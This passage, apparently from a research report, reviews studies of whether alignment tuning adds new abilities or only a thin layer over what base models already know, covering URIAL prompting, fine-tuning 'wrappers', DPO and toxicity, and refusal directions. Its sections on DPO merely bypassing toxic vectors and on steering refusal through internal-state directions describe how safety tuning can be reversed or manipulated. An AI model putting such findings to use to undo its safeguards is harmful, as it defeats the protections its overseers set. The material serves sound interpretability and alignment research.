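These percentages make the models look more alike than they are. In a 200-token answer, the base model would rank a different token first at about 45 positions, and about 16 of the tuned model's choices would fall outside the base model's top three. The base model is also given everything the tuned model has already written, so it never has to choose the approach or recover from its own mistakes. In the RLVR experiment described earlier, changing 4% of tokens recovered 90% of the gain in accuracy, so a few tokens can matter a lot. Many other tokens, such as the second half of a long word, are so predictable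 that almost any two competent models would agree on them. Comparing the tuned model with an unrelated base model would show how much agreement to expect between models that don't share an origin.

Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour from base models with a prompt, a method they call URIAL. The prompt is about 1,000 tokens long and contains three worked examples and general instructions adapted from Llama 2's chat version. The examples are written in the style of a chatbot, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a short summary. Language models scored the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. The table shows the average scores.

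| Model | Base, simple template | Base, URIAL | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Plain worked examples raised the 7B Llama model's score only to 3.18, so most of its improvement came from the style of the examples and the added instructions. Its safety score rose from 1.57 with the simple template to 4.29 with the URIAL prompt, and to 4.97 with eight examples. A base model can therefore act much like a chatbot, including refusing harmful requests, without any change to its weights.

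It is less clear that the answers were equally accurate. The factuality rating rose from 3.56 with plain examples to 4.16 with URIAL. The new style may have helped the model retrieve information from its training, or the judge may have rated the answers higher because they sounded authoritative. Lin and colleagues also say tuning may still be necessary for mathematics, programming and agents.

### Gains that continue after the style is right

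In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on tasks with checkable answers, using up to 10,000 examples per task. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where b is a constant fitted to each curve. If b were 3, eight times as many examples would double the accuracy.

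Among the wrong answers, formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling with more training data. The kind of example also mattered. The table compares two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 examples of the task itself. The "multi-step questions" require combining several facts.

| Test | LIMA examples: correct | Task examples: correct | Judge preferred LIMA version | Judge preferred task version |
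|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On arithmetic, a GPT-4o judge using LIMA's own judging prompt overwhelmingly preferred the model that got far fewer answers right. This is a serious problem for evidence based on preferences between answers, including LIMA's. URIAL rated factuality separately, but its ratings could have a milder form of the same bias.

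Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the superficial alignment hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. Their results refute the claim that a handful of examples is enough to achieve everything tuning can. But accuracy could also have risen because more tuning better elicited abilities the model already had.

One of their own tests illustrates the difficulty. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly, which rose to 32% after fine-tuning on multi-step questions that contained no news from after that date. The fine-tuning couldn't have taught it the events, so the improvement must have come from better guessing, better use of older knowledge, or events that had somehow reached the pretraining data.

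Style and ability are also hard to separate in reasoning, because a change of style can raise a maths score without teaching the model any maths. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the part of tuning that a change to the model's output layer could reproduce. This part mostly made the model organise its answers into steps, with openings such as "To find", and the steps led to more correct answers.

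### Measuring how much information tuning adds

A 2026 retest replaces the word "superficial" with a number. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, ask how long a computer program has to be to reach a given score on a task when it has access to a model's weights:

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T using weights θ

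The program might contain a prompt, some training data or a set of changes to the weights. The researchers compress prompts and data with the model itself, so text to which the model already assigns a high probability takes up little space. A token with a probability of one half takes up one bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes up about ten. A short program therefore adds little new information to the model.

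On the school arithmetic test GSM8K, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Programs this short were mostly prompts with worked examples. Half a kilobyte is too small to hold a method for understanding and solving thousands of word problems, so nearly all of the ability must already have been in the base model. The main experiments used checkpoints from the end of the first pretraining stage, before Olmo 3's developers added instruction data.

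Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no conflict between their definition and the rising curves in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. Under their definition, a model can reach a good score with very little information and still need much more to reach the best possible score. This settles part of the dispute by changing the hypothesis from the claim that tuning teaches almost no new abilities to the claim that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

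Results for two smaller models illustrate the difference. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits, or 625 kilobytes, to reach its best arithmetic score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved the score little, so post-training had made the ability reachable with a much shorter program. SmolLM3 3B, however, reached at most 58.4% before post-training, compared with 82.8% after it. The pretrained version's score levelled off only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model. A program that large could replace all the weights, so reaching even 58.4% took a substantial change to the model.

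Post-training may have created the ability behind the 24-point difference, but someone could still find a better short program, because the method gives only an upper limit on the length needed. SmolLM3's post-training data also included this test's training set, which may explain part of the improvement.

### A thin layer over an intact ability

Prompting can show that an ability is present, but not what fine-tuning did to the network. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied this in small models whose abilities they had chosen. In their main experiment, they trained a model to count letters in a string, mostly the letter *a*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings that often had exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could get these strings right by counting each *a* and adding one.

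After fine-tuning, the model often failed when asked to count *a*. But when Jain and colleagues deleted between 5 and 15 neurons, it could count *a* again and got worse at counting *b*. Deleting neurons can't teach a model to count, so the ability must have survived fine-tuning. They call the added part a *wrapper*, a small change that turns the output of an old ability into the answer for a new task. The wrapper appeared when they fine-tuned at a low learning rate, so that each update changed the weights only slightly.

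They also retrained the fine-tuned models on the original task and compared them with a control model that had never learned it. When fine-tuning had used abilities closely suited to the new task, the models relearned the original task after 100 to 1,000 updates, while the control needed about 4,500 to learn it.

A test on more natural text used small models that wrote children's stories. The researchers trained them to include plot twists on request, then fine-tuned them to stop. In one comparison, both the fine-tuned model and a control that had never seen twists included them in 12% of stories. After 30 updates of retraining, the fine-tuned model included them in 56% and the control in 31%. These figures are weak evidence of recovery, because almost all the paper's percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 16 stories. The prediction loss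 is better evidence, since it fell quickly in the fine-tuned models and never got as low in the controls.

### When a score collapses but the knowledge remains

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that something similar happens when language models learn one task after another. They call a drop in performance *spurious forgetting* when the model has lost the connection between a task and the knowledge it needs, but not the knowledge itself. In experiments on synthetic data, the first few updates on a new task could break that connection.

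A result that Lin and colleagues cite as evidence of forgetting may partly have another cause. Fine-tuning a 13B Llama model on SuperNI, a large collection of language tasks, cut its score on the reasoning test BBH from 36.9 to 2.8. Many BBH questions have only a few possible answers, so a model that could no longer reason at all but still guessed in the required form should have scored well above 2.8. Part of the drop must therefore come from how the model responded, and we can't tell from the score how much reasoning ability it lost.

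### Evidence of real damage

One result from Jain and colleagues does point to real loss. They trained a probe to read the number of *a*'s from the model's internal states. In most conditions, the probe did about as well after fine-tuning as before. It did worse when the model had seen hardly any examples of counting *b* in pretraining and was fine-tuned at the higher of their two learning rates, a tenth of the average rate in pretraining.

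Retraining was also less effective when the model had hardly practised counting *b*. The fine-tuned model needed about 3,000 updates to count *a* perfectly again, only a third fewer than the control. If the ability had been intact beneath a thin wrapper, it should have returned much faster. Fine-tuning had probably damaged the counting ability but left something that helped the model relearn it.

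This is still weak evidence about chatbots, because the models were tiny and were fine-tuned on examples of one narrow task, not on preferences. But it does show that fine-tuning doesn't always just add a wrapper, and that the damage depends on the size of the updates and on what the model had learned beforehand.

### How DPO reduced toxic language

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of preference tuning by applying DPO directly to a base model, GPT-2 medium, using pairs of harmless and toxic continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, with little effect on general text prediction.

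To find where the toxicity came from, they looked at the parts of each layer that add information to the model's running state. The output of one such part is

Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the current state, σ is a simple nonlinear function, vᵢ is a fixed vector that makes certain words more likely, and kᵢ determines how strongly x activates vᵢ. Some of the vectors make insults and swear words more likely. Subtracting just one of these from the final state lowered the base model's toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vectors affect what the model writes.

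DPO barely changed these vectors or their keys. Every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its values before DPO. Instead, many tiny adjustments across the layers moved the state x away from the regions that activate the toxic vectors, so the model added less of them. Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing the ability rather than removing it, and report that the change is easy to reverse.

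This is the clearest evidence from model internals that preference tuning suppresses behaviour, but it comes from a small 2019 model and a single behaviour. The researchers also generated the toxic training examples by steering GPT-2 with the same toxicity probe they used to find the toxic vectors, so the training may have acted on exactly the features they then studied. Preference data from real users would match those features less closely. Toxic language is also more a tendency than a skill, and a model could keep its vocabulary for insults while losing a harder skill, such as following a long proof.

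### Facts and truth in larger models

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), Du, Li and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. To find where a model processes a fact, they used pairs of sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They ran the model on the false sentence but replaced its internal state at one layer and word with the corresponding state from the true sentence. If this shifted the model's output towards "TRUE", that location carried information about the fact.

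They repeated this for every layer and word and averaged the results over many pairs to make a map for each model. For Llama, the correlation between the base and tuned maps ranged from 0.979 to 0.998 across seven datasets. But the method sets the weaker half of each map's range to zero, which hides small differences and can raise the correlation. Also, a map averaged over 238 pairs would hardly change if tuning had erased one city's location. Question-by-question scores, like those of Harmon and colleagues, are better at detecting such losses.

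Du and colleagues also moved internal states between models. States from the base model almost always worked in the tuned one, but the reverse often failed. Apparently, the tuned model can still use the old way of representing facts but has also developed new ones that the base model can't use.

Researchers studied truthfulness by subtracting a model's average internal state on false statements from its average on true ones. The resulting direction was very similar in the base and tuned models. On six datasets, a probe built from the base model identified true statements from the tuned Llama's internal states with 81% to 99% accuracy, at most 2.3 percentage points below a probe built from the tuned model itself. Adding the base model's direction to the tuned model's states also changed the tuned model's verdicts from "FALSE" to "TRUE" as effectively as adding the tuned model's own direction.

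### Refusal and confidence

Refusal changed more. Du and colleagues calculated a refusal direction from each model's internal states on harmful and harmless requests, then added it to those states while the model read harmless requests. This table shows how often each version of Llama refused.

| Direction added | Base | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| The model's own | 59% | 100% | 100% |
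| The base model's | 59% | 85% | 8% |
| The SFT model's | – | – | 98% |

The base model's refusal direction worked well in the SFT model but hardly at all in the instruct model. The SFT model is the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 checkpoint, while the instruct model is Meta's own, trained on different SFT data. Because the instruct model wasn't trained from that SFT checkpoint, the result doesn't show that preference tuning replaced the old refusal mechanism.

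The result also doesn't show that tuning created refusal from nothing. *Base LLMs refuse too* found that chat tuning strengthened an existing mechanism in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, and that a direction from the chat model could make the base model refuse. Du and colleagues tested the same two families and found limited transfer from base to tuned. Both findings can be true. The base Llama refused only 21% of harmful requests, so the direction calculated from its states may mostly represent a harmful topic and be only weakly connected to refusing.

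To study confidence, Du and colleagues examined *entropy neurons*, which make a model's probabilities more or less sharply peaked without changing their order. They selected ten in each model's last layer and found that the base and tuned models mostly had the same ones, with similar weights. They conclude that these neurons don't explain why tuned models are more confident. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they compared the neurons' weights but not how strongly the neurons fire. In GPT-2, DPO left the toxic vectors' weights almost unchanged but greatly reduced their effect. Tuning could likewise have changed the entropy neurons' effect without changing their weights much, which would fit the earlier finding that a tuned model's hidden states still contain information about which answers are doubtful.

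### What a probe can prove

Several of these findings depend on probes, and researchers disagree about what a successful probe means. Jain and colleagues define a model as having an ability if a linear readout from any of its layers gives the right output. By that definition, a model that can no longer state how many *a*'s are in a string can still count them if a probe can read the number. In this report, an ability counts as suppressed only if it returns in the model's own answers.

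The stricter standard is better for judging what tuning hides, because a probe can compute part of the answer itself. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that a transformer's internal states, if computed exactly, preserve all the information in its input. A sufficiently powerful classifier could therefore recover a string from the states and count its *a*'s. A simple linear probe is much less likely to do this. Its success shows that the information is easy to read from the states, but the network may still not use it, as with Laubrock's negated statements.

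Changing the internal states gives stronger evidence. Du and colleagues added the truth direction and the model reversed its verdict, which shows that information along that direction can affect the output. But their prompts contained four worked examples and asked only for "TRUE" or "FALSE". A model could use the direction to reject "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and still answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital in conversation.

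A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is lost either, because it may be there in a form that a linear classifier can't detect. The evidence of damage to letter counting is more convincing because the probe result was weaker and the model was also slow to relearn the skill. Researchers could run both tests on full-sized chatbots.
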